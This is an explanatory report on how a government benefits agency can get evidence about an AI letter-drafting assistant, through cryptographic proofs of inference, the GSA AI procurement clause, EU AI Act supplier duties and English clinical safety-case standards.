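A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. It lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. For a language model, the vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes one exact set of weights without disclosing them. It then proves a statement of the form:

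reply = F(committed weights, prompt)

where F is the calculation the model performs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test scores. The vendor proves the model's output on every item of a public test and packages the proofs into a certificate that a model with those private weights reached the stated score.

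The main obstacle has been the computing time needed to produce proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main measurements. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end graphics processor can then prove about 110 tokens per second. Each proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary server. Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics processor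 time as running the model.

At these speeds, proofs for the agency's 500 test letters would be quite manageable. They would take about 80 minutes to produce and two and a half hours to check, and the agency would have to download just over nine gigabytes. A vendor could not provide proofs for all its traffic without vastly more computing power, but it could provide them for tests, or for a random sample of letters that the agency picks afterwards.

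The restrictions are more of a problem than the price. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, for the instructions, the case file and the letter together, which is too little for most benefit cases. By default, as Solberg describes it, each proof confirms only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but against a looser standard. That setting doesn't check the random choices that many services make between likely tokens, and it still passes a letter that somebody has cut off before the paragraph about appeals.

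Solberg's own system, Sable, handles up to 16,384 tokens and covers the entire reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. It proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits open models, whose weights are already public. An agency that rents an open model from a host it doesn't entirely trust could find Sable more useful than FlashProve.

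Neither FlashProve nor Sable can prove an ordinary model's results exactly, because rounding varies with the hardware. Each instead proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The most likely token in FlashProve's version differs from that in the usual 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions in ordinary text, and in Sable's at about 14% for the 32-billion-weight model. A test result with a proof therefore describes the whole-number version, and the agency would need its caseworkers to use that version too.

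Song claims to avoid this problem with FlashProve-Next, which is meant to work with commercial services as they run today without revealing hidden prompts. The most complete result Song reports is a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds of GPU time.

The mathematics also has to match the software. The FlashProve team has computer-checked proofs that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to compare the three by hand.

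Even a flawless proof shows only that a reply came from the model the host committed to. A host could commit to a compressed model on the first day and validly prove that every reply came from it, so the vendor has to confirm publicly which commitment belongs to which version. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's suggested uses is for regulators to enforce that only approved models are served. Somebody would have to keep a register of approved commitments for this to work.

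A proof cannot make a poor test relevant. A proven score of 0.97 on forbidden content would still be no evidence about deadlines. Human assessors with inside access can notice that a test misses the point and ask for another, whereas a proof can establish only a claim specified beforehand. Proofs of past tests remain valid, but they stop being useful to the agency when its endpoint switches to different weights. The agency could detect the switch only if each new letter came with a proof or attestation.

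### What each record can support

None of these records can show that caseworkers read the drafts. Evidence for that has to come from the agency itself, for example from a log of how long each draft stays open before a caseworker sends it. For the agency's main claims, the four kinds of record offer the following:

| Claim | Component list | Signature | SOC 2 or FedRAMP | Attested test or proof |
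|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs the tested version | The version the supplier meant to deliver | The host has the right file, if it checked | Staff follow a procedure for changes | Yes, if every reply carries one |
| Amounts and deadlines are correct | At most, the supplier's own test results | Nothing | Nothing | A reliable score, if the test used benefit letters |
| Letters mention the right to appeal | Whether the product includes a filter | The filter's code is unaltered | Nothing | A reliable score, if the filter was part of the test |
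| Letters don't reveal other people's details | Perhaps a known limitation | Nothing | Outsiders can't easily reach the case files | A reliable score, if the test looked for leaks |
| A caseworker corrects the remaining errors | Nothing | Nothing | At most, that this is the agency's job | Nothing |

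## What procurement contracts let the buyer see and test

The benefits agency has to get test results, component lists and change records from the firms that hold them, and its right to ask for them usually comes from a contract. The agency's only contract is with the integrator. The integrator has a contract with the host, and the host has one with the vendor. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. If the vendor has promised to send the host a list of known faults in each model version, the agency can't demand the list and may not know it exists.

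Buying through a cloud marketplace often leaves the agency in the same position. When the host or a reseller sells a model as part of its own service, the agency's contract is with that firm. Some marketplaces ask the agency to accept the vendor's standard terms, which creates a contract with the vendor, but those terms may not mention test data.

The agency can write the duties it needs into its one contract and require the integrator to impose the same duties on its suppliers. Procurement lawyers use "flow-down" to mean a term that the main contractor must pass on. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other public bodies can buy through, wrote a standard clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, that relies partly on flow-down. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

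If the benefits agency already had its contract by then, the new terms wouldn't apply automatically. The memo that governs such changes, Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), lets contracting officers add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something in return. The rest of this example assumes the agency bought its assistant under a new GSA contract that includes the clause.

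### How the clause changed

GSA circulated a first draft of its AI safeguarding clause in January and another in March, then opened a formal comment period in June (Holland & Knight, 2026). Companies immediately criticised the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). They objected to its broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

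Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out what GSA changed in June. For the final version, the main accounts are Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The changes that matter most to the agency's evidence are these:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
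|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except those built into common products such as word processors | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools |
| Firms below the main contractor | The main contractor answers for all of them | Four roles, each with its own set of duties | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
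| Documents | Existing commercial documentation, on request | An exception for source code, weights and trade secrets | On request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor deals with the problem | The same | At any time |

The scope matters to a benefits office because a letter-drafting assistant could easily be a feature of the word processor caseworkers already use. The June draft might have excluded such a feature, but the final clause expressly covers document tools. However, the clause does not normally apply to AI that contractors use only internally. If the agency paid a firm to write its letters and let the firm choose the software, the agency might have none of these rights over the same letters, unless the contracting officer had written the software into the contract.

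Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) gives the clause's June title, which refers to safeguarding data within language models, whereas the March title referred to safeguarding AI systems. The new title fairly describes what the clause does best. The clause gives the agency a much firmer basis for stopping a supplier from training on claimants' files than for finding out whether the supplier's model gets deadlines right.

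### Documents and trade secrets

The March draft had the longest list of documents. It required contractors to provide, on request, system cards or their equivalent, known limitations, performance figures, and anything else the government needed to evaluate the system's performance and risks. But this duty covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If the vendor had already tested its model on official letters, the agency could have argued that it was entitled to the results, but the contractor would not have had to run such a test if nobody had done so.

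The June draft added that the contractor did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. The benefits office could do little with the weights, but trade secrets are a much wider category. In US law, a trade secret is roughly any information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A vendor could plausibly claim that its hidden prompts, filter rules and private test questions are trade secrets, and the agency could not easily dispute the claim without seeing the material.

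Vendors need some protection because their competitors also sell to the government. But a narrower exception could let them withhold the test questions and still require them to disclose basic facts about each test, such as its size and the model version.

GSA's final clause drops the list of "unbiased AI principles" but still requires vendors to provide related documentation and testing methods, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). The principles come from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The agency could therefore learn how a vendor checks for political slant, but that would not be evidence about appeal deadlines.

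### Which firms the duties reach

The March draft made the main contractor responsible for any firm that "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the AI system. In June GSA replaced this with four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that runs it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. These closely match the benefits agency's vendor, host and integrator, with the integrator filling two of the roles. Each role had a companion clause, so the main contractor had to work out which role each of its suppliers filled.

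Companies told GSA that this put duties on the wrong firms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Palantir, which sells a platform that can run other firms' models, considered it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control".

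Nvidia warned that the flow-down would shut open models out of government contracts. The publisher of a free model may have no relationship with the government and never receive any of its data, so it cannot accept the duties. Nvidia proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the flow-down obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

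GSA largely adopted this principle in its final clause, which removes the four roles. According to Wiley, the clause's duties flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the product. To meet the definition of a subcontractor, a firm must also process, transmit or handle government data itself.

For the benefits agency, the result depends on how the integrator buys the model. If the host runs a copy of the model on its own computers, the case files reach the host but may never reach the vendor, in which case the clause's duties cover only the host. If the integrator sends requests to the vendor's own service, the vendor processes every case file and owes the integrator those duties too, even though the model and the letters could be the same.

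Nvidia's principle works well for privacy, since a firm that never receives a case file cannot leak it. But it works badly for safety evidence, because the vendor has the test results and hears about faults from other customers whether or not it sees the agency's files. The June draft would have applied to the vendor, at least formally, so the final version lost useful coverage.

Still, the June approach would have been hard to enforce. The publisher of a free model may not know that the benefits agency exists and so cannot notify it. A large commercial vendor, which depends little on any one customer, could refuse the terms. It would be more realistic to require the integrator to collect whatever the vendor publishes about each version, ask for the rest, and tell the agency what the vendor refused to provide.

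The Coalition's argument about control is also weaker than it seems. An integrator chooses the vendor, the version, the host and the settings, and it can test the assembled assistant every day, even though it cannot stop a vendor from retraining a model. It is reasonable to hold the integrator responsible for those choices. The final clause leaves the main contractor responsible for meeting the whole clause and requires "best efforts" in vetting and overseeing subcontractors.

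Civil society groups had mostly different concerns. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the final text as a stronger basis for protecting government data. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could use the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which GSA kept in the testing terms, to exclude vendors whose content they disliked. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, saw a tension between protecting sensitive government information and not driving vendors away. These are serious points, but none of them concerns the vendor's test results, which a safety case for benefit letters needs.

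### What a subcontractor's attestation is worth

The main contractor has to demonstrate compliance through its flow-down terms, vetting records and attestations from subcontractors. The host might sign a statement that it does not train on government data and will report harmful changes. The agency can cite that statement in its safety case as evidence of what the host promised, but it is much weaker evidence of what the host has done, because nobody outside the host has checked.

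The agency also has no contract with the host, so it normally cannot sue the host for breach of contract over a false attestation. It would have to act against the integrator, which would then have its own claim against the host. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This duty applies if the host secretly trains on case files, but not if the model gets worse while the host keeps to its commitments.

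### Notice of harmful changes

Under a separate term, the contractor must give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes outputs more biased, less accurate or less truthful, or that weakens safeguards. The March draft had the same period. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning.

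If the host compresses the model on 14 April, for example, the integrator might not notice until 5 May, after caseworkers complain about wrong deadlines. It then has until 12 May to tell the agency. If it does so that day, it has met its obligation, although the agency has sent 28,000 letters since the change. An integrator that runs no tests may never identify the problem, so the term gives the agency the least protection from contractors that need the most oversight.

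The agency can partly correct this by running its own tests and sending the integrator the failures. The integrator can then hardly deny having identified a problem. The agency will already know that the letters have got worse, but it should learn from the notice what changed.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a material change. In the earlier change record, wrong deadlines rose from 8 to 13 in 500 test letters, with six old errors corrected and 11 new ones. If the old and new models were equally good, a split at least this uneven between new and corrected errors would occur by chance about one time in three, so the integrator could conclude in good faith that nothing had changed. But if the increase is real, an agency sending 1,000 letters a day would send ten more wrong deadlines a day. The agency could avoid the argument by writing a threshold into its order, such as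 a rise of five or more errors on an agreed set of cases, and accepting some false alarms.

Changing the host can matter as much as changing the model, because identical weights can give different results on different inference engines. The March draft required 30 days' notice before the contractor added a service provider or materially changed an existing one. PilieroMazza's summary of the June draft also listed provider substitutions and routine model updates among the changes that required notice. An agency should require advance notice of such changes in its own order, because a seven-day notice after the event can't prevent a switch to an untested host.

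### Access to the next model

When a contractor plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency side-by-side access to the old and new versions, with documentation. In all three drafts, the minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency can then run its closed cases through both versions and compare the letters one by one, which is better evidence than two totals from different months.

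However, the final clause has a weaker rule for when a third party controls the retirement, as it does for the benefits agency. The integrator then has to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor as soon as it becomes available, but it does not have to provide 30 days. The March draft did not have this exception. Most agencies that buy through an integrator should probably plan for the weaker rule, because the integrator seldom decides when a model retires.

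The five-day limit still helps. In the earlier example of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement, the agency had 26 days to test the successor because the integrator took two weeks to forward the notice. The limit would require an integrator that received the notice on the first day to forward it by 7 October, which would leave the agency 33 days. But the five days start only when the notice reaches the integrator, so a slow host could use up the extra week.

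Zava advises buyers to ask when the evaluation period starts and which endpoint they can use. The endpoint is especially important for the benefits agency, because if the integrator offers the bare successor model without the integrator's prompts and filter, the agency could spend the whole period testing something its caseworkers will never use. Zava also suggests asking to see the upstream notice, so the agency can check whether the integrator's proposed dates leave any slack.

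### Tests that the agency runs itself

The right to test is the most useful part of the clause for the safety case. The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. The benefits agency can therefore test the complete assistant, including the integrator's prompts and filter, at the endpoint that caseworkers use. It can check answers about amounts, deadlines and appeal rights in every language it needs, without asking the vendor for anything.

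GSA softened one part of this right. Under the March draft, the contractor "must provide tools and interfaces" for automated testing, but the final clause requires only best efforts. An integrator whose product works only through a web page could say it tried and failed to build an interface. Caseworkers would then have to paste in 500 closed cases by hand. Zava recommends trying the testing method during a pilot, while the agency can still choose another product.

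The vendor's own terms could also limit testing. Wiley reports that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. That settles a dispute between the agency and the integrator, but it may not settle one between the integrator and a vendor whose standard terms restrict benchmarking, because the vendor never agreed to the clause. The integrator should get the vendor's permission before promising the agency a right to test.

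The agency's test cases need protection too. The March draft treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors could not use to train models. It also did not require the government to reveal its methods. Neither term would stop a supplier from recognising the test cases in its logs and handling them with special care.

If a test goes badly, the agency can suspend use of the model at any time. Under the earlier drafts, a suspension lasted until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. Under the final wording, the government decides the timing, so the agency can stop using the assistant as soon as it has a serious doubt and investigate afterwards. Caseworkers would have to write letters themselves in the meantime, so the right is much more useful to an office that has kept enough staff to do this.

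The contractor has only a limited financial reason to prevent such failures. When an agency ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system, but GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The June draft had already narrowed the liability to contractors that failed to fix a breach of the unbiased AI principles after written notice, so wrong deadlines would not have counted.

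### Records of intermediate steps

The clause also lets the agency see some of how the assistant produced a letter. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the model chosen for each request, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to collect this through a documented interface.

A record of the sources, models and human reviewers involved in each letter could help the agency find out things it cannot tell from the finished letter. If a letter states the wrong amount, the list of sources might show that the assistant looked up last year's benefit rules, and the agency could then search for other letters that used the same page. If the integrator uses a router to choose between models, the record of models might show that 40 of the 500 test letters came from a version nobody had approved. The log of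 human reviewers supports a claim about privacy, since it can show which of a supplier's staff read a claimant's file.

The duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, so an integrator that keeps few records has little to hand over. The March draft also required reasons for each choice of model, and direct links and relevant excerpts for every source. The Coalition objected that contractors could not compel model providers to disclose intermediate steps at the level the June draft required. If a required function does not exist when the contract starts, the final clause lets the contractor develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an alternative in the meantime.

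According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the summary lists the right page of the benefit rules, the agency knows that the assistant retrieved the page, but not whether the model used it. The agency should therefore use these records to investigate errors and confirm which version ran, and base its claims about the letters' contents on tests.

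### A British template for suppliers' answers

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald, proposes a system card template for suppliers to fill in. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published the paper in 2024. The template covers the legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical information that national security bodies need about AI they buy from outside, and officials use the answers to judge whether the system meets their requirements.

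The form is better than a duty to hand over existing documents because the buyer chooses the questions. A benefits agency could adapt it to ask how often the assistant gets deadlines wrong in housing benefit letters, and "we have not tested this" would be a useful answer. If the agency asks about the supply chain before purchase, it also learns who the host and vendor are while it can still choose another bid.

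But a template doesn't entitle the agency to an answer. The integrator may have to leave the vendor's part blank, and a card it completes in March will be out of date after the model changes on 14 April. Unlike a national security body, a benefits office usually can't offer a supplier cleared staff and secure rooms for sharing sensitive details, so it should expect more blanks.

The template and the clause would work better together. The agency could make a completed card a condition of the contract and require a corrected card with every notice of change. For each blank, the integrator could name the firm that has the information and say when it requested that information. This would take the integrator little time, and the agency could copy the entry into its list of assumptions.

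### What agencies can expect to obtain

Agencies have had only a few weeks to use the GSA clause, so it is too early to judge how often contractors give notice on time or provide a working test interface. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of standing contracts, on 6 November 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

The industry comments give some evidence of what integrators could get from their suppliers before the clause. Palantir called the June terms "fundamentally incompatible" with normal commercial practice for AI. The companies had an interest in exaggerating the difficulty. But when their association told GSA that contractors cannot compel a provider to disclose intermediate steps, it also implied that many of its members' customers don't receive those records now. A benefits agency with an older contract should assume that it doesn't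 receive them either until the integrator shows otherwise.

Demanding more could also leave the agency with fewer bidders. Some companies warned in the summer that they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts. After the final text came out, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, acknowledged many improvements but said some terms could still keep technology firms out of the public sector. A small benefits office that writes a much stricter contract than GSA's may receive no offers, so it should decide which evidence it cannot do without. The rights to test the assembled assistant and to suspend it would be sensible priorities, because neither depends much on what the vendor is willing to reveal.

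The agency also has to keep whatever it obtains. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes, backups and copies, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants, but it could destroy the only record of which version drafted a letter that a claimant disputes two years later. The March draft required tools for exporting data in open formats, and the agency should use whatever export its contract provides before it approves the deletion. It should save test cases, drafts, change notices and logs of which model produced each answer. The agency should also direct the contractor in writing to keep any tuned model the agency may need to test again.

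## Legal duties to pass evidence between suppliers and deployers

A benefits agency rarely has the bargaining power to get much evidence from a large vendor by contract, but a law can require the vendor to supply it. The European Union's AI Act does this for AI in general, and two English standards do it for digital products in health care. Suppose the agency is in an EU country rather than the United States.

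### From the vendor to the integrator

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The agency is a deployer. The integrator is the "provider" of the assistant because it sells the product under its own name. It is also a "downstream provider" because the assistant contains another firm's model. The vendor is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

Article 53 requires the vendor to document its model for two audiences. Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive. Annex XI is longer and lists what the vendor must give, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models:

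| Information about the model | For the integrator | For the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs | Yes | Formats |
| Type and source of the training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Training methods and reasons for the main design choices | No | Yes |
| Test results | No | Yes, if the model poses "systemic risk" |

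Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most capable ones, whose failures could harm society at large.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes the documentation that integrators receive as high-level and much narrower than what authorities receive. A vendor could supply every item on the integrator's list without disclosing how often the model gets an appeal deadline wrong. But the list is a minimum, and the Act also requires the documents to give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. An integrator could argue that this entitles it to some test results. The vendor could reply that the results are trade secrets, which Article 53 allows it to protect.

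The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form, which marks who each item is for. Vendors that sign the code also commit to answering a downstream provider's reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The code is voluntary, and vendors that don't sign can use other means to show the AI Office that they comply. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the form largely keeps to the two annexes and so doesn't close the integrator's information gap.

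Vendors of open models have a wider exemption. If a vendor releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, it doesn't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. It still has to publish a summary of the training data. An integrator that chooses an open model can therefore examine the weights but may receive less documentation than a customer of a closed model.

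### From the integrator to the agency

Article 53 does not entitle the agency to any information directly, because the agency is not a downstream provider. The integrator must give the agency detailed information only if the assistant counts as "high-risk". The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, or to grant, cut or reclaim them. An assistant that only drafts the wording of a decision a caseworker has already made probably falls outside the list, though the boundary is uncertain. If it falls outside, the agency depends on its contract for almost all the information it wants.

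For a high-risk system, the integrator must supply instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the integrator measured, known circumstances that could cause harm, and the human oversight the system needs. The agency must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the integrator and the authorities.

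The integrator needs facts from its own suppliers to write accurate instructions. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. For the benefits assistant, those firms would include the vendor and the host. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The law leaves the specifics to the parties, so a large vendor could still offer every customer the same document with little detail.

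The exception for open-source suppliers is narrower here, covering tools, services, processes and components but not general-purpose models. The publisher of an open-source model might therefore owe the integrator no documentation under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with it. It is unclear how this would work for a publisher that doesn't know who has downloaded its model. Nvidia raised much the same problem about the American procurement clause.

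### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons as late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For the benefits assistant, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Who informs whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Vendor informs integrator | In force since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
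| Written agreements (Article 25(4)) | Vendor, host and other suppliers inform integrator | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Integrator informs agency | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and reporting of risks (Article 26) | Agency informs integrator and authorities | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The December 2027 date covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The trade site ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The duties now in force under the Act therefore require vendors to give information to integrators, but do not require integrators to pass it on.

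The agency could wait much longer than December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's introductory text, whether a system qualifies for this exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model, so the integrator could keep selling an unchanged product to new customers. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

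The regulation doesn't settle whether a new model inside the same product is a significant change in design, and the integrator has an incentive to call the change routine. An agency that wants the Act's protection earlier could agree with the integrator in advance that any replacement of the model counts as a significant change.

### When the agency becomes the provider

Suppose the integrator sold the assistant only for drafting letters, but a manager at the agency notices that it summarises case files well and asks it to recommend which claims to refuse. Once the high-risk rules apply, this change of purpose will make the system high-risk and the agency its provider under Article 25. The agency will then have to manage the risks, test accuracy, write the technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act, although other firms hold most of the evidence it needs to do so.

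The integrator stops being the provider of that particular system but has to cooperate. The 2026 amendments spell out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The agency's new role should also entitle it to written agreements with the vendor and the host, neither of which had a contract with it before. Under the amendments, a firm that breaches either duty can be fined. For a large firm, the maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

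But the integrator can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. This seems fair to a firm that never meant its software to judge claims, and it may deter agencies from repurposing the software. However, if a manager overlooks the sentence, it does not protect the people whose claims the assistant assesses. The agency would then have all the duties of a provider without the integrator's documents or test access.

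Changing the model is a separate matter. A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified one, with its own duties under Article 53. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose the vendor trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and the integrator fine-tunes it once on 50,000 letters of 400 tokens each:

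50,000 × 400 = 20 million tokens

20 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 1 ÷ 750,000

Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the integrator is far below the threshold. It has no duty to write model documentation for the tuned version, and the vendor's documents still describe the original model. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the Act may not require anyone to record what the tuning changed, even if it weakened the effects of the model's safety training.

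### What a recruiter still cannot find out

Recruitment is also on the high-risk list, and Punzi and colleagues used it to work out what evidence a provider would need. Their example system extracts facts from CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and produces a shortlist for human recruiters. It uses another company's language model without further training. They worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to break the Act's technical requirements down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, with between one and 22 questions per item.

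The bank could answer many of the questions by testing its own system, even with a closed model. An open model would let it go further:

| What the bank has to explain | Evidence with a closed model | Extra evidence with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts in a CV affect the score | Prompts, and tests that remove one fact at a time | Analysis of how much weight the model gives each fact |
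| How the system calculates the score | The vendor's model card and the bank's reasons for its choice of metrics | The scoring algorithm |
| How it handles faults or changes in another firm's model | Version control, a fallback and alerts for odd results | Reports from its own tests for regressions after a change |

If the bank removes a university's name from 200 CVs and the scores fall, it learns that the name matters and can change its prompt. But it may not learn whether the vendor's training data favoured certain universities, or whether the next model version will do the same. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but the recruiter can tell an applicant only as much as the system's provider has been able to discover.

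Punzi and colleagues argue that access to the fuller Annex XI documentation would help downstream providers comply. This is convincing for questions about training data and design choices, but less so for accuracy, because a description of how the vendor trained its model wouldn't show how well the model scores Italian CVs for bank jobs. The bank would still have to test that itself.

The study analyses the law and doesn't report how vendors respond when banks ask for documents. Some vendors may share more than they have to. Six of the researchers also work for a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, and banks that build on other firms' models would benefit from wider disclosure. But the lack of standard terms for written agreements between suppliers is not a matter of the researchers' judgement. Under the Act, the AI Office is expected to recommend such terms, and Punzi and colleagues report that it had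 not yet published any. Meanwhile, buyers can adapt the model contract clauses that a network of public purchasers drafted with the Commission's support.

### Paired safety cases in English health care

The English health service goes further than the AI Act by requiring two safety cases for each product. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess its product's clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the hospital or other organisation deploying it to assess the risks of using it there. Each must produce a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and the current versions to 2018.

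These rules make the modular approach mandatory. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own. If the benefits office worked under similar rules, the integrator would write one safety case for the letter assistant, and each office would add another about its caseworkers, letters and computers.

The two safety cases connect through their hazard logs, which list the ways a product could cause harm and the controls that reduce each risk. Some controls are part of the product, and others are the hospital's responsibility. Concentric Health makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment. Its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has a section for the controls that the hospital must put in place, which the hospital can fill in from a filtered view of Concentric's own hazard log.

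A template like this saves work and makes a hospital less likely to miss a control the manufacturer relies on. But Concentric's template already includes the conclusion that the product is appropriate for clinical use, with a blank for the hospital's name, and the statement that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. A busy hospital could fill in its name without looking for hazards of its own. Haddon-Cave saw this danger in safety cases that start from their conclusion.

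Manufacturers must share the DCB0129 report, and hospitals have a right to ask for it, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, a manufacturer can keep its risk files to itself and disclose only the risks that remain. The English rule therefore gives deployers the manufacturer's safety argument as well as the remaining risks.

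The deployer may still have to ask for the evidence. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), by the consultancy Safehand, describes the present arrangement as a "pull" and proposes a "push", in which manufacturers would send each report in good time before a release or keep the latest one permanently available online. The recipient could be another manufacturer, so the rule would also help an integrator that builds on someone else's product. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 5* (2025) also proposes a duty to warn customers promptly about safety defects. The warning would describe the problem, the possible effect on patients, any workaround and when to expect a repair.

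An error in QRISK2, a calculator that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, shows why such warnings matter. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients with wrong scores.

Their study is also the best evidence on whether organisations follow the standards. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 reported 14,747 deployments of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation using it. Where organisations supplied assurance data, about 17% of deployments had both safety cases, 13% had one and 70% had neither. The median organisation had both for 25.6% of its products.

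These percentages are imprecise, partly because hospital trusts probably didn't all count the same things. Some reported only three digital products, while one reported 1,115. Official guidance has also described the scope of the standards inconsistently. The study counted reports without judging their quality. A hospital with no DCB0129 report on file may be using a product whose manufacturer has written one, but for the evidence chain, a report that never reached the hospital is almost as bad as no report. Even with these limitations, the counting errors would have to be enormous for actual compliance to be good.

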